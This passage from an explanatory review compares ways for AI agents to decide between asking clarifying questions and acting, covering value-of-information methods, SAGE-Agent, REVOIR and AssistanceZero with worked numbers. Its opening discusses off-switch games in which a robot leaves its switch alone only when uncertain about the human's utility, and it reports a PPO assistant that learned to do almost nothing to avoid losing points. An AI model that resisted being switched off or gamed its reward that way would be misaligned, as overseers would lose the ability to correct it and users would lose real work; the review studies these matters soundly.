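The result also assumes that asking the human carries no penalty. With a penalty of 2, deferring is still worthwhile at 70 or 90 per cent but not at 99. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) examines how a penalty for sending messages changes the best strategies. It also confirms that the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

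Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) found in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that deferring can be wrong even when the human is perfectly rational and asking carries no penalty, because the human may not know what the agent knows. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. The user's operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the user knows which. The agent has a script that works on only one version, equally likely to be either, and only the agent knows which.

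| | Script for version 1.0 | Script for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks for permission, the user has to decide without knowing which script the agent has. Users with version 2.0 should agree, since they gain 2 on average, and users with version 1.0 should refuse. The average gain over all cases is 1. If the agent instead runs the 1.0 script without asking and asks only about the 2.0 script, the average rises to 1.75.

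Garber and colleagues show that the agent can safely leave every decision to the user if it can tell them everything it has observed. "This script works only on version 1.0. Shall I run it?" lets the user choose correctly every time, and the average rises to 2. An agent that asks for approval should therefore include the facts the user needs to decide. In some of their games, though, allowing the players a limited number of messages makes the agent defer less when both play optimally.

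### Planning without an exact solution

Of the three approximations in use, one-step lookahead takes the least computation, because the agent needs to simulate only one answer to each question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues chose it for REVOIR because, they argue, exact planning is intractable and existing POMDP solvers can't handle intents and questions written in ordinary language. One-step lookahead is weakest when questions are useful only in combination or when the agent could learn more by waiting. A designer can reduce the first problem by including pairs of questions among the candidates.

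An agent can look further ahead by sampling possible conversations instead of covering all of them. It draws an intent at random from its belief, simulates a conversation with a user who has that intent, and records the total reward. It repeats this many times, running more simulations of the openings that have done well so far. Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use for chess and Go, works this way. In the example with two date formats, simulations that ask about both files lose 20 and those that merge immediately lose 50 on average, so a search two questions deep should find the right plan. The drawback is that sampling can take a lot of computation. If a language model has to write every simulated question and answer, 500 conversations with two questions each take about 2,000 model calls before the agent says anything to the user.

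A designer can instead do most of this work in advance by training a policy, a rule that maps the conversation so far to the next action. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) does this for an assistance game set in Minecraft. A human builds a house block by block, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

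They first tried PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy towards actions that earned more reward. The assistant learned to do almost nothing, because most of its blocks were wrong early in training and doing nothing was the easiest way to avoid losing points. Even after several adjustments, it built only 7 per cent of the house.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts the finished house and the human's next move, and a tree search uses those predictions to compare actions. The network also learns to choose the actions that the search selects. With a simulated human, this assistant built 27 per cent of the house and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158. After training, it did equally well without the search, so it needed that heavy computation only during training.

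The policy still depended on a model of the human. Models that assumed people play almost optimally predicted real players badly. They completed about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while people completed 25 per cent. Laidlaw and colleagues got the best results with a model that combined imitation of recorded players with some planning. Human participants rated the resulting assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for one trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistant than when they built alone.

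This assistant couldn't ask questions. It could only move, wait, and place or remove blocks. It learned from watching, and from corrections such as a player knocking a block off a wall that was too high. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to act well under uncertainty about a person's goal, but it doesn't test when to interrupt someone. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to language models by treating messages as actions. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the task was completed. They expect that a model trained this way over whole conversations would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, but they haven't tried it.

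## How can a language model estimate the value of a question?

Horvitz wrote down the inputs to the value-of-information formulas in advance for LookOut, but nobody can do this for every request a language-model agent might receive. Dong and colleagues therefore have the model supply most of the inputs itself while it works on the request.

### One question, step by step

Suppose again that a wrong deletion loses 100 and a question loses 2. The method would handle the request to delete "the old staging database" like this:

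1. The model receives the request and the candidate intents, A and B, and writes a probability for each. It gives A 0.9 and B 0.1, so deleting A now would lose 10 on average.
2. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers. One is "Is it the three-year-old copy?"
3. For each question, it predicts what a user with each intent would answer. Here a user who wants A would answer "yes" and a user who wants B would answer "no", so the agent expects a "yes" 90 per cent of the time.
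4. It adds the question and one possible answer to the conversation, as if the user had replied, and writes its probabilities again. It then does the same for the other answer. Say it gives A 0.97 after "yes" and B 0.80 after "no".
5. The agent picks the best action after each answer. It expects to lose 3 after "yes" and 20 after "no", which averages 4.7. The VoI is 10 − 4.7 = 5.3, and the net VoI is 3.3.
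6. The agent asks the question with the highest net VoI, or acts if none is above zero. After a real answer it starts again, up to a maximum number of questions.

With five yes-or-no questions, this takes about 17 model calls before the agent says anything: one for the probabilities, one for the questions, five for the predicted answers and ten for the revised probabilities.

Step 4 departs from Bayes' rule. If users who want A always say "yes" and users who want B always say "no", either answer reveals which one the user wants, so the question is worth 10, not 5.3. Dong and colleagues have the model estimate the probabilities afresh so that it can take the answer's meaning into account, but these estimates may contradict the predictions in step 3.

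### How well it worked

Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains. In a version of Twenty Questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals. In a medical version, based on real conversations between doctors and patients, it had to pick one of 15 diseases. In a flight task, it saw which flights a user had chosen in five earlier rounds and predicted which of three new ones the user would prefer. The last domain was WebShop, a simulated online shop. The researchers removed details such as size or colour from the shopping request and had GPT-4o score the purchase from 0 to 1.

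"Ask or Proceed" compares VoI with four simpler policies: acting without questions, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needs to, and asking until the model's stated confidence reaches a threshold. It tests several fixed numbers and thresholds, then compares VoI with the best setting for each task and cost. This is a demanding comparison because a designer wouldn't normally know the best setting in advance.

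They combined the two guessing games into a single score. The scores in their appendix correspond to ten animal games worth 1 each plus one diagnosis worth 10, minus a penalty for each question, so the maximum is 20. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, VoI scored 14.14 and the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. But always asking 20 questions about the animals and ten about the disease scored 14.40, because the penalty was so small that there was little reason to be selective.

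According to Dong and colleagues, VoI matched or beat the best tuned baseline in 18 of 20 conditions. They don't list the 20, but the appendix covers 12, from two models, two costs and three sets of tasks (with the guessing games combined). VoI is ahead in seven of these, level in two and behind in three, by 0.26 on the 20-point scale and by 0.02 and 0.01 on WebShop's one-point scale. The claim seems fair if "matched" includes narrow losses.

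VoI did clearly worse when questions were expensive. These are the combined scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash at five costs:

| Cost per question | Best tuned baseline | Baseline score | VoI score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Confidence threshold 0.9 | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | Confidence threshold 0.9 | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | Confidence threshold 0.5 | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
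| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The largest gain in the table, 1.36, is about 7 per cent of the maximum score. For the same model, task and cost, the appendix reports 4.05 for VoI and 3.79 for the best baseline, a gain of only 0.26. At a cost of 0.01, the appendix reports the larger gain, 1.42 compared with 0.34 in the table. VoI is ahead in both sets of figures, but the size of its lead is uncertain because they disagree.

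The loss when each question deducts 0.20 points is more revealing, because an agent with accurate inputs can't do worse on average than one that never asks. Such an agent asks only when a question is worth more than the points it deducts. The appendix lists the score for never asking as 0.70, not 0, since a blind guess is sometimes right, so VoI may have lost by more than the table shows. Much better policies were available. When each question deducted 0.05, the VoI agent diagnosed half the patients correctly with about seven questions each. Had it done the same at 0.20 and guessed the animals blindly, it would have scored about 3.7. It probably lost so much because it kept asking about animals, where each question deducted a fifth of the value of a correct guess.

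### Animals and diagnoses compared

Dong and colleagues illustrate the effect of stakes with an animal guessing game and a medical diagnosis game, both at a cost of 0.05. In the animal game, the VoI agent stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, with a stated confidence of 55 per cent. The agent with a confidence threshold of 90 per cent asked nine more questions and gave the same answer. In the diagnosis game, the confidence-threshold agent stopped after nine questions and wrongly chose irritable bowel syndrome. The next question was still worth 0.70 at that point, so the VoI agent continued and correctly diagnosed constipation after 13 questions.

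The threshold 1 − c/L predicts this pattern, though two chosen games can't show how often it occurs. The averages fit the prediction less clearly. At the same cost, Gemini asked 4.2 questions per animal and 7.0 per diagnosis, but GPT-4.1 asked 11.5 and 8.0. The tasks differ in more than their stakes, since it takes more questions to narrow down 100 animals than 15 diseases. GPT-4.1 also barely responded when the cost of asking rose from 0.01 to 0.05, going from 11.8 questions per animal to 11.5, while Gemini halved its questions.

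The animal game also suggests that the agent asks too many questions when the penalty for asking is high because it overestimates their value. A yes-or-no answer can at most double its chance of guessing right, because it makes one guess after each of the two possible answers, and neither guess can contribute more to that chance than the current best guess's probability. After the first answer, which established only that the animal was a mammal, the model stated a confidence of 5 per cent. Another yes-or-no question could then add at most 0.05 to the chance of guessing right, or 0.10 if "maybe" was also allowed, but the agent valued it at 0.26.

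The 5 per cent comes from a separate prompt, so the probabilities in the VoI calculation may have been higher. But a single mammal would have needed a probability of at least 13 per cent, which is hard to justify that early in the game. After the next two answers, the agent valued another question at 0.22 and then 0.20. With these estimates and a cost of 0.20, it would have asked its second and third questions, then stopped and wrongly guessed "otter".

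In the diagnosis, the best next question was worth 0.34 after two answers but 2.15 after three. If each question had cost 0.50, one-step lookahead would have stopped after the second answer and missed the more valuable question. The method can therefore ask too much because of the model's estimates, or stop too soon because it looks only one step ahead.

### Questions about tool arguments

Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, avoid asking the model for probabilities. Their system, SAGE-Agent, uses the fact that an agent usually acts by calling a tool with named parameters. A flight-booking tool, for example, needs a destination, a date and a class. The language model drafts several possible calls and marks any value it can't determine as unknown. A simple rule then sets the certainty of each parameter:

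- 1 if the model has filled in a value
- 1 divided by the number of options if the value is unknown and the options are limited
- 0.0001 if the value is unknown and could be anything

SAGE-Agent multiplies these numbers to get the certainty of a whole call. If everything is filled in except the class, which has three options, the certainty is one-third.

The language model also writes candidate questions and labels each with the parameters it covers. A question divides the possible calls into groups, one for each possible answer. SAGE-Agent adds up the probability of the most likely call in each group and subtracts the probability of the most likely call now. Suri and colleagues call the result EVPI, though it is the VoI of one question with a reliable answer. Suppose the agent has to delete one of two databases and write the log in one of two formats, and the four possible calls are equally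 likely. Asking about either the database or the log format would raise the probability of the most likely call from 0.25 to 0.5, so each question is worth 0.25.

The two questions have equal value because SAGE-Agent gives a utility of 1 to an exactly correct call and 0 to any other. Deleting the wrong database therefore counts as no worse than using the wrong log format. A version that accounted for the harm of each error would need a loss for each wrong parameter, which tool descriptions don't normally contain.

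SAGE-Agent subtracts a penalty from a question's score for every earlier question about the same parameter, so the first question about each parameter carries no penalty. It stops asking when the best remaining score is less than α times the probability of the best call, with α set to 0.1. For a question that would resolve all uncertainty about the call, this rule amounts to a fixed confidence threshold. If the best call has probability p, the question is worth 1 − p, and the agent stops when 1 − p < 0.1p, or when p is above about 0.91. Suri and colleagues suggest choosing α according to how critical the task is and say that a larger α produces more questions. But their formula implies that a larger α makes the agent stop sooner, so a designer who raised α for a dangerous task would get an agent that asked fewer questions.

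SAGE-Agent's developers tested it on ClarifyBench, their own benchmark of 716 tasks in document editing, vehicle control, share trading, travel and file management. A language model simulated the user. With GPT-4o on ambiguous requests, SAGE-Agent made 59.7 per cent of the required tool calls correctly and asked 1.39 questions per task. The best alternative, an ordinary agent with the tool descriptions in its prompt, got 55.7 per cent right and asked 2.56 questions. With the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, SAGE-Agent got 54.6 per cent right and the best alternative 52.5, again with fewer questions. The headline gain of 7 to 39 per cent is relative to the alternatives' scores. With GPT-4o, it is a gain of 4 to 17 percentage points.

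The reduction in questions seems more important than the gain in accuracy. Raising the repetition penalty's weight from 0 to 0.5 cut questions by 18 to 27 per cent and changed the accuracy measures by less than 3 per cent, which means that many of the questions it removed were redundant. But the agent still asked 1.08 questions per task when the user's request left nothing out.

Suri and colleagues also used the certainty score to train models on about 9,000 examples from When2Call, a dataset in which a model must choose between calling a tool, asking a question, refusing and answering directly. Their training method, GRPO, has the model write several responses to each prompt and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. They multiplied the reward for choosing the right kind of action by the certainty of the call if the model called a tool, and by 1 minus that certainty if it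 asked a question.

Accuracy rose from 36.5 to 65.2 per cent for a model with 3 billion parameters and from 36.7 to 62.9 per cent for one with 7 billion. With the same training but no certainty weights, the larger model reached only 45.1 per cent. These figures are the best of three runs in each setting, so typical results may be lower.

The training reward also doesn't account for stakes. Correctly deciding to ask for a missing file name earns nearly the full 2 points because the name could be almost anything, while asking whether to delete a file permanently, when that is the correct decision, earns only 1 because there are just two possible answers. Training therefore gives a model more reward for asking about details with many options than about yes-or-no choices with serious consequences.

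### Choosing the most even split

The agent in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) chooses questions by information gain, so it needs no utilities. It writes a sample of possible solutions and five candidate questions, then works out the answer each solution implies for each question. It treats all the solutions as equally likely, so the best yes-or-no question is the one that divides them most evenly. With 20 solutions, a question that splits them 10 to 10 provides 1 bit of information, and one that splits them 19 to 1 provides 0.29 bits.

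According to one paper, language models are better at producing solutions than at judging questions directly. In Twenty Questions with animals, the paper's method did better than asking the model for one good question or having it pick the best of five. The advantage was much smaller with GPT-4o-mini than with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, so it may shrink further with newer models.

In a second experiment, the agent had to write a program from an incomplete description. Its questions were test cases, such as what the program should return for a given input. The agent could run each candidate program to see how that program would answer a question, instead of relying on a model's prediction. After four questions, more of the programs it wrote were correct than when the model chose the test cases unaided.

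Kobalczyk and colleagues also tried weighting the animals by the probabilities the language model assigned them, which did significantly worse than treating them all as equally likely. They conclude that the model's probabilities are biased towards certain solutions and don't reflect what the user has in mind.

An agent can use equal probabilities to choose which question to ask, but not to decide whether to ask. If it treats two databases as equally likely, it will always expect to lose 50 by guessing, even when the conversation clearly points to one of them, so it will always ask. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address when to stop asking. When Suri and colleagues ran an adapted version of this method on ClarifyBench, it asked 3.42 questions per ambiguous task, more than any other method with GPT-4o.

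### When the agent is too sure

Suppose the agent gives its best interpretation a probability of 0.98 when the correct probability is 0.85. The loss is 100 for a mistake and 5 for a question. The agent calculates an expected loss of 2 from acting, which is less than 5, so it acts. The expected loss from acting is actually 15, so on each such request the agent loses an average of 10 more than if it had asked.

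The same overconfidence does no harm if the stakes are much lower or much higher:

| Loss from a mistake | Expected loss the agent calculates | True expected loss | Decision | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 3 | Act | Act |
| 100 | 2 | 15 | Act | Ask |
| 1,000 | 20 | 150 | Ask | Ask |

The overconfident agent decides wrongly only when the loss from a mistake, L, is between 5/0.15 = 33 and 5/0.02 = 250. Below that range it should act without asking, and above it the agent asks despite its overconfidence. An underconfident agent, which believes its probability of being right is 0.85 when it is 0.98, would ask at L = 100 and lose 5 to avoid an expected loss of 2. That adds 3 to its average loss, compared with 10 for the overconfident agent.

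Dong and colleagues checked how often the model's top candidate was right at each level of probability. The probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diagnoses, a difference they attribute to the complexity and noise of medical symptoms. They note that VoI still did about as well as the best baselines or better, and they expect it to improve as calibration does. The results at low question costs support this, but unnecessary questions did little harm at those costs. At a cost of 0.20, unnecessary questions were enough to make the method worse than never asking.

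Overconfidence seems to be common. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports that the evidence on calibration is mixed, but that training on human ratings of a model's answers can make its stated confidence less reliable and more overconfident. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes an earlier comparison with human judgements in which reasoning models rarely gave mid-range probabilities and leaned towards the extremes, where the thresholds for high-stakes actions lie.

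A designer can use past records to correct some of this overconfidence. If the agent was right on 85 of the last 100 requests where it stated 0.98, the software can replace 0.98 with 0.85. But calibration alone isn't enough because, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out, a system that always states its average success rate is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish clear requests from unclear ones. At these stakes, an agent that always stated 0.85 would ask about every request.

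Even specialists' estimates of the value of information (VoI) depend heavily on the probabilities they assume. In a medical decision analysed in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), perfect information was worth about £329 per patient under the main assumptions, but from £84 to £514 under other plausible ones. An agent should probably treat a net VoI close to zero as no clear reason either to ask or to proceed.

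### When the agent updates badly

A model that starts with reasonable probabilities may still revise them badly after an answer. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) reports a test in which a language model with a strong prior belief saw 25 facts that supported it and 25 that contradicted it. The model's belief fell to 0.51, as if it had no prior, while an explicit Bayesian update gave 0.74. An agent that lost its prior this way whenever it simulated an answer could calculate a negative VoI for a useful question and never ask it.

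More capable models seem to update their beliefs more accurately. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pre-trained models followed the theorem more closely. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested models on Twenty Questions and on a made-up protein classification task for which they could calculate the right probabilities. Models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning first. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities when a formula existed and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could run code, they came close even on problems with no exact formula.

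The method of Dong and colleagues could therefore be improved simply by using ordinary code to apply Bayes' rule to the model's step 3 predictions of how a user with each intent would answer. That would remove the ten calls for revised probabilities and guarantee that no question has a negative VoI before the penalty for asking it is subtracted.

The code would have to allow for wrong predictions. Suppose the model predicts that a user who wants A would answer "no", and the user says "yes". If the code treats the prediction as certain, A's probability drops to zero and no later answer can raise it. If the code treats predictions as 95 per cent reliable, A's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.32 and can recover. *BED-LLM* (2025), another system that chooses questions by information gain, also avoids treating predicted answers as certain, and reports substantial improvements over earlier methods.

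SAGE-Agent has a different weakness, because it never checks how confident the model is. If a user asks for a flight to London and the model fills in Heathrow, SAGE-Agent gives that parameter a certainty of 1, just as it would if the user had named Heathrow. Suri and colleagues say their approach separates what the user left unclear from what the model is unsure about, but this is true only if the model leaves blank every parameter the user didn't specify. They note that language models often invent missing arguments.

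### When the right intent isn't on the list

An agent can also be too sure because it has overlooked a possibility. Suppose that in one request in ten, the user means something the agent hasn't listed. An agent that gives its best candidate a probability of 0.98 is then right at most 0.9 × 0.98 = 88 per cent of the time, even if its probabilities are perfect whenever the list is complete. If each mistake carries a loss of 100, the agent expects to lose 2 per request but loses about 12 on average.

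Asking doesn't always fix this. If the developer wants to delete a third database, C, and the agent asks "Do you mean A?", the developer will answer "no". An agent that has listed only A and B will then be certain the developer means B and delete it. The open question "Which database do you mean?" would have revealed the mistake. Dong and colleagues use closed questions because the calculation needs a finite set of answers, but a designer could add "neither of these" to the set.

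This failure can't appear in the experiments with animals and diseases, because the prompt gave the agent every possible answer. Dong and colleagues reply that they fixed the options to isolate the decision about when to ask, and leave open-ended dialogue to later work. That is a reasonable test of the rule, but an agent working for a real developer has to write its own list of possible answers.

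Kobalczyk and colleagues had the model write the list of animals and found two things that helped. Asking for a "diverse and representative" set raised a measure of its variety from 0.46 to 0.57 with ten animals, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 with 30. It also helped to have the model check each animal against the answers so far and replace those that didn't fit. This helped more as the answers accumulated, because the model increasingly suggested animals the user had already ruled out. Filbry and colleagues similarly removed and added candidates in every round.

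Checking a list of candidate intents removes wrong ones, but the agent has to write new candidates to find an intent that is missing. Neither step measures how likely it is that something is still missing. The robot system KnowNo always included "an option not listed here", and a VoI agent could do the same. The designer could set that option's probability by counting how often users in past requests wanted something the agent hadn't considered.

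### Where the utilities come from

Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because it has no confidence threshold to tune, but someone still has to set the stakes and the penalty for asking. In the guessing games, Dong and colleagues set both themselves. They defend giving every question the same penalty as a first approximation and note that any other penalty function could replace it. The experiments don't test whether a language model could infer on its own that a wrong diagnosis is ten times as bad as a wrong guess about an animal.

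Rough estimates of cost and stakes may be good enough, though. Dong and colleagues ran the agent with a stated cost of 0.01 per question and also calculated its score as if each question had cost 0.05. Since only the ratio of cost to stakes matters, this is equivalent to overstating the stakes fivefold. On the guessing games, GPT-4.1 scored 9.10 with the wrong cost and 9.07 with the right one, while Gemini scored 3.68 with the wrong cost and 4.05 with the right one. In the flight task, GPT-4.1 did slightly better with the wrong cost (0.28 against 0.25), probably because the agent with the right cost asked too few questions.

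A language model could misjudge the stakes by much more than a factor of five, for example by assuming without checking that a database has a backup.

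## When is it better to act and be corrected?

In most of the calculations so far, the agent's action ends the task. In practice, the user often sees the result and can object, so acting can also give the agent information.

Suppose an agent is 80 per cent sure which of two staging databases the developer wants it to take offline. Asking a question lowers the developer's utility by 3. If the agent takes the wrong one offline, the developer can write "no, the other one", and the agent can swap them. This correction lowers the developer's utility by 5, because the developer has to notice the mistake, explain it and wait.

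If the agent acts first, the developer has to correct it in one case in five. Each correction is a burden of 5, so the average burden of acting first is 0.2 × 5 = 1. Asking first imposes a burden of 3 every time, so the agent should act.

Now suppose taking the wrong database offline also ruins a colleague's overnight test run, a loss of 50. The developer's correction brings back the database but not the test run. The expected loss from acting first is then 0.2 × (5 + 50) = 11, so the agent should ask.

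If k is the cost of a correction and D is the damage that a correction can't repair, the agent should ask when

(1 − p)(k + D) > c

This is the earlier threshold with k + D in place of L. With c = 3 and k = 5, it gives:

| Lasting damage (D) | Ask when confidence is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.945 |
| 500 | 0.994 |

The formula assumes that one correction is enough to identify the right database, which is true when there are two. If there are ten equally likely ones, a developer who only writes "not that one" leaves nine possibilities. The agent would guess wrong 4.5 times on average, for a total penalty of 22.5, compared with 3 for asking "Which one?"

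*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a robot recovering from a failure. It assigns a loss of 1 to a correct repair, 3 to a question and 10 to a wrong repair, because the robot has to carry out the wrong repair, undo it and start again. If the robot's diagnosis is right 40 per cent of the time, the expected loss is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. At 80 per cent, the expected loss is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking, so it should act.

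Acting can also bring out preferences that a question would miss. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), for example, people who asked an agent to buy toothpaste often didn't specify a brand until they saw the agent choosing one they didn't want. If a user would answer "any brand" and then object to the choice, the question is worth less than it seems, and it may work better for the agent to show the user a full basket before paying.

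### How REVOIR compares asking with acting

REVOIR, the system that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built on assistance games, makes this comparison with a language model. For a user who has asked an ambiguous factual question, it works like this:

1. The model lists five hypotheses about what the user wants and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR scales the scores so that they add up to 1 and uses them as weights. On later turns the model can drop or replace hypotheses, and it scores them all again.
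2. The model writes an answer, then scores from 0 to 1 how well that answer would serve each hypothesis. The weighted average, minus any cost of reading the answer, is the immediate value of acting.
3. If the user can object, the model plays a user with each intent and writes the correction that user would send. It then updates the weights and writes a new answer. REVOIR multiplies the value of these second attempts, minus the cost of the corrections, by the chance that a correction will be needed, and adds the result to the value of acting.
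4. The model writes five candidate questions. For each one, it plays a user with each intent, writes that user's reply, updates the weights and works out the value of acting afterwards. The average, minus the cost of the question and the reply, is the value of asking that question.
5. REVOIR asks the best question if its value is higher than the value of acting. Otherwise it acts.

Costs depend on word count, with user-set limits on how many words they are willing to read and write per message. A message within the limit has zero cost. Above the limit, the cost rises linearly and reaches 1 at twice the limit. With a writing limit of 50 words, for example, a 75-word reply has a cost of 0.5. A one-line question with a one-line reply has zero cost, even though it interrupts the user. The general theory allows a cost for wrong actions, but this cost function doesn't include one. It can therefore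 represent a correction with a cost of 5, but not an additional 50 of damage from the action itself.

A user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Edmund Gwenn did in the 1947 film, and Richard Attenborough did in the 1994 remake. Suppose REVOIR gives the older film a weight of 0.7, and that an answer scores 0.9 if it names the actor the user wanted and 0.1 otherwise. Naming Gwenn is worth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Asking which film the user means is worth 0.9, minus a penalty for the extra exchange. If the user can't object to the answer, REVOIR should ask as long as that penalty is less than 0.24.

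If users can object, those who meant the remake will do so and then get the right name. Naming Gwenn straight away is therefore also worth 0.9, minus 0.3 times the burden of a correction. This is better than asking unless a correction is more than three times as burdensome as the question and reply.

REVOIR's own figure for naming Gwenn would be slightly higher, because it takes two shortcuts. It sets the chance of a correction to 1 minus the largest weight, here 0.3, instead of simulating whether each user would object. It also still counts the rejected answer's score of 0.1, so the total is 0.66 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.93. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues argue that the error from counting this score is small because an answer that a user rejects scores close to zero. But if the wrong answer were half right and scored 0.5, the error would be 0.15, enough to make REVOIR answer when it should ask. The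 first shortcut also assigns a 30 per cent chance of correction to an answer that names both actors, even though either user would probably accept it.

### Value of information against information gain

Their first experiment used CondAmbigQA, a dataset of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with several possible meanings and a reference answer for each meaning. They tested agents on 380 question-meaning pairs. GPT-4o-mini played the user and scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The agent could ask up to ten questions. In one version, the conversation ended when the agent answered, and in the other, the user could object up to five times.

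With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, an agent that answered without asking questions scored 0.495, and one that paraphrased the reference answer scored 0.619. A difference of 0.02 is therefore about a sixth of the possible improvement.

To compare VoI with information gain, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a version of REVOIR that values certainty about the user's intent instead of the quality of the answer, and kept everything else the same, including the costs. A third version ignored costs and asked questions until its uncertainty fell below a threshold tuned beforehand. With GPT-5.4-mini and no corrections, both alternatives came close to REVOIR in accuracy but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

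With Llama-3.1-8B, the information-gain version went from 2.0 questions to 9.1 as the word limits rose, but its score peaked at 0.540 after 5.3 questions. REVOIR reached 0.553 after 5.6 questions and asked no more even at the highest limits. The theory predicts this, because an agent can keep learning about a user's intent after its answer has stopped improving.

REVOIR had less of an advantage over ReAct, a common agent design in which the model writes a line of reasoning before each move. On the same small model, ReAct scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions, while REVOIR scored 0.544 with 4.0 questions and processed more than six times as much text. With Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct asked very few questions and its answers were substantially worse than REVOIR's.

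Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for each question from the score and chose each method's best setting for each penalty size. They report that, without corrections, REVOIR did best whenever the penalty exceeded 0.008. But an agent that never asks incurs no penalty, and by the figures in their appendix it scores higher than REVOIR once the penalty exceeds about 0.022. Even with its lowest word limits, REVOIR asked an average of 1.9 questions, which raised accuracy by 0.042. Lower limits might have fixed this, but the experiment didn't include any.

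### What changed when users could object

An agent that expects corrections should ask less. The total of questions and corrections should often fall too, because the agent needs a correction only when it is wrong. With Llama-3.1-8B, the averages per conversation were:

| Method | Questions, no corrections possible | Questions plus corrections |
|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, lowest word limits | 1.94 | 2.24 |
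| REVOIR, highest word limits | 5.57 | 3.85 |
| Information gain, lowest limits | 1.96 | 3.63 |
| Information gain, highest limits | 9.06 | 10.21 |
| Uncertainty threshold | 3.86 | 11.86 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 5.09 |

Only REVOIR reduced its total, at six of the seven settings. The total rose at the seventh, which had the lowest word limits and which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used for their main results. At that setting, REVOIR asked about half as many questions as before but needed 1.25 corrections per conversation. Its accuracy was higher with corrections at every setting.

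ReAct asked more questions when users could object (4.45) than when they couldn't (3.80), even though its prompt said it could answer sooner and learn from the user's feedback. By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped asking when it expected corrections, under every method except information gain. So a model can make this adjustment without an explicit calculation, though Haiku may have been following the prompt.

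Longer reasoning didn't help models decide when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to very high. At every level above low, it asked very few questions, and its accuracy rose only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models followed a similar pattern. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that the models use the extra effort to write a better answer rather than to judge whether a question would help. The prompt's instruction to ask only if a clarification would "substantially help" may also contribute, since a model that reasons more may apply it more strictly.

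Instead of asking or choosing one interpretation, an agent can cover several in a single answer. With more than minimal reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher by answering directly than any of the methods that could ask. Its answer about *Miracle on 34th Street* listed the actors from four versions, so it covered whichever one the user meant. The scoring didn't penalise length. A list may well be the best response to a question about a film, since the user can find the right line in seconds. This approach doesn't work for destructive actions such as deleting a database, because the agent would have to delete every database the developer might have meant.

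### Planning a breakfast

The second experiment used a benchmark from *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025), in which an agent prepares breakfast in a simulated kitchen for a person with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The score is the share of these preferences the agent satisfies. Patel and colleagues also trained an agent for the task with a method called Reflection-DPO. A "teacher" model that knows the preferences shows the right action, and a "student" model learns either to take that action or to ask for the information it would need to predict it.

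REVOIR used no training. It satisfied 56.0 per cent of preferences for new people and 58.8 per cent for people whose profiles were among the examples in its prompt, with about two questions per task. Reflection-DPO satisfied 42.9 and 44.1 per cent and asked nearly ten. These are the results for new people, all with Llama-3.1-70B:

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
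| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, whole profiles, no examples | 33.0–36.4% | 2.0–2.4 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, no examples | 49.5–51.0% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 55.8–56.0% | 1.9–2.0 |
| Agent that knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

All the tested versions of REVOIR used the same rule for deciding when to ask. The version with six complete preference profiles did no better than ReAct, but when each of 16 possible preferences had its own probability, preference satisfaction was about 15 percentage points higher. Most of the gain over ReAct therefore seems to come from representing the agent's beliefs better, with the examples adding more, so the experiment is weak evidence for the decision rule itself. The penalty for each question was also only 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the experiment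 hardly tested a trade-off between asking and acting.

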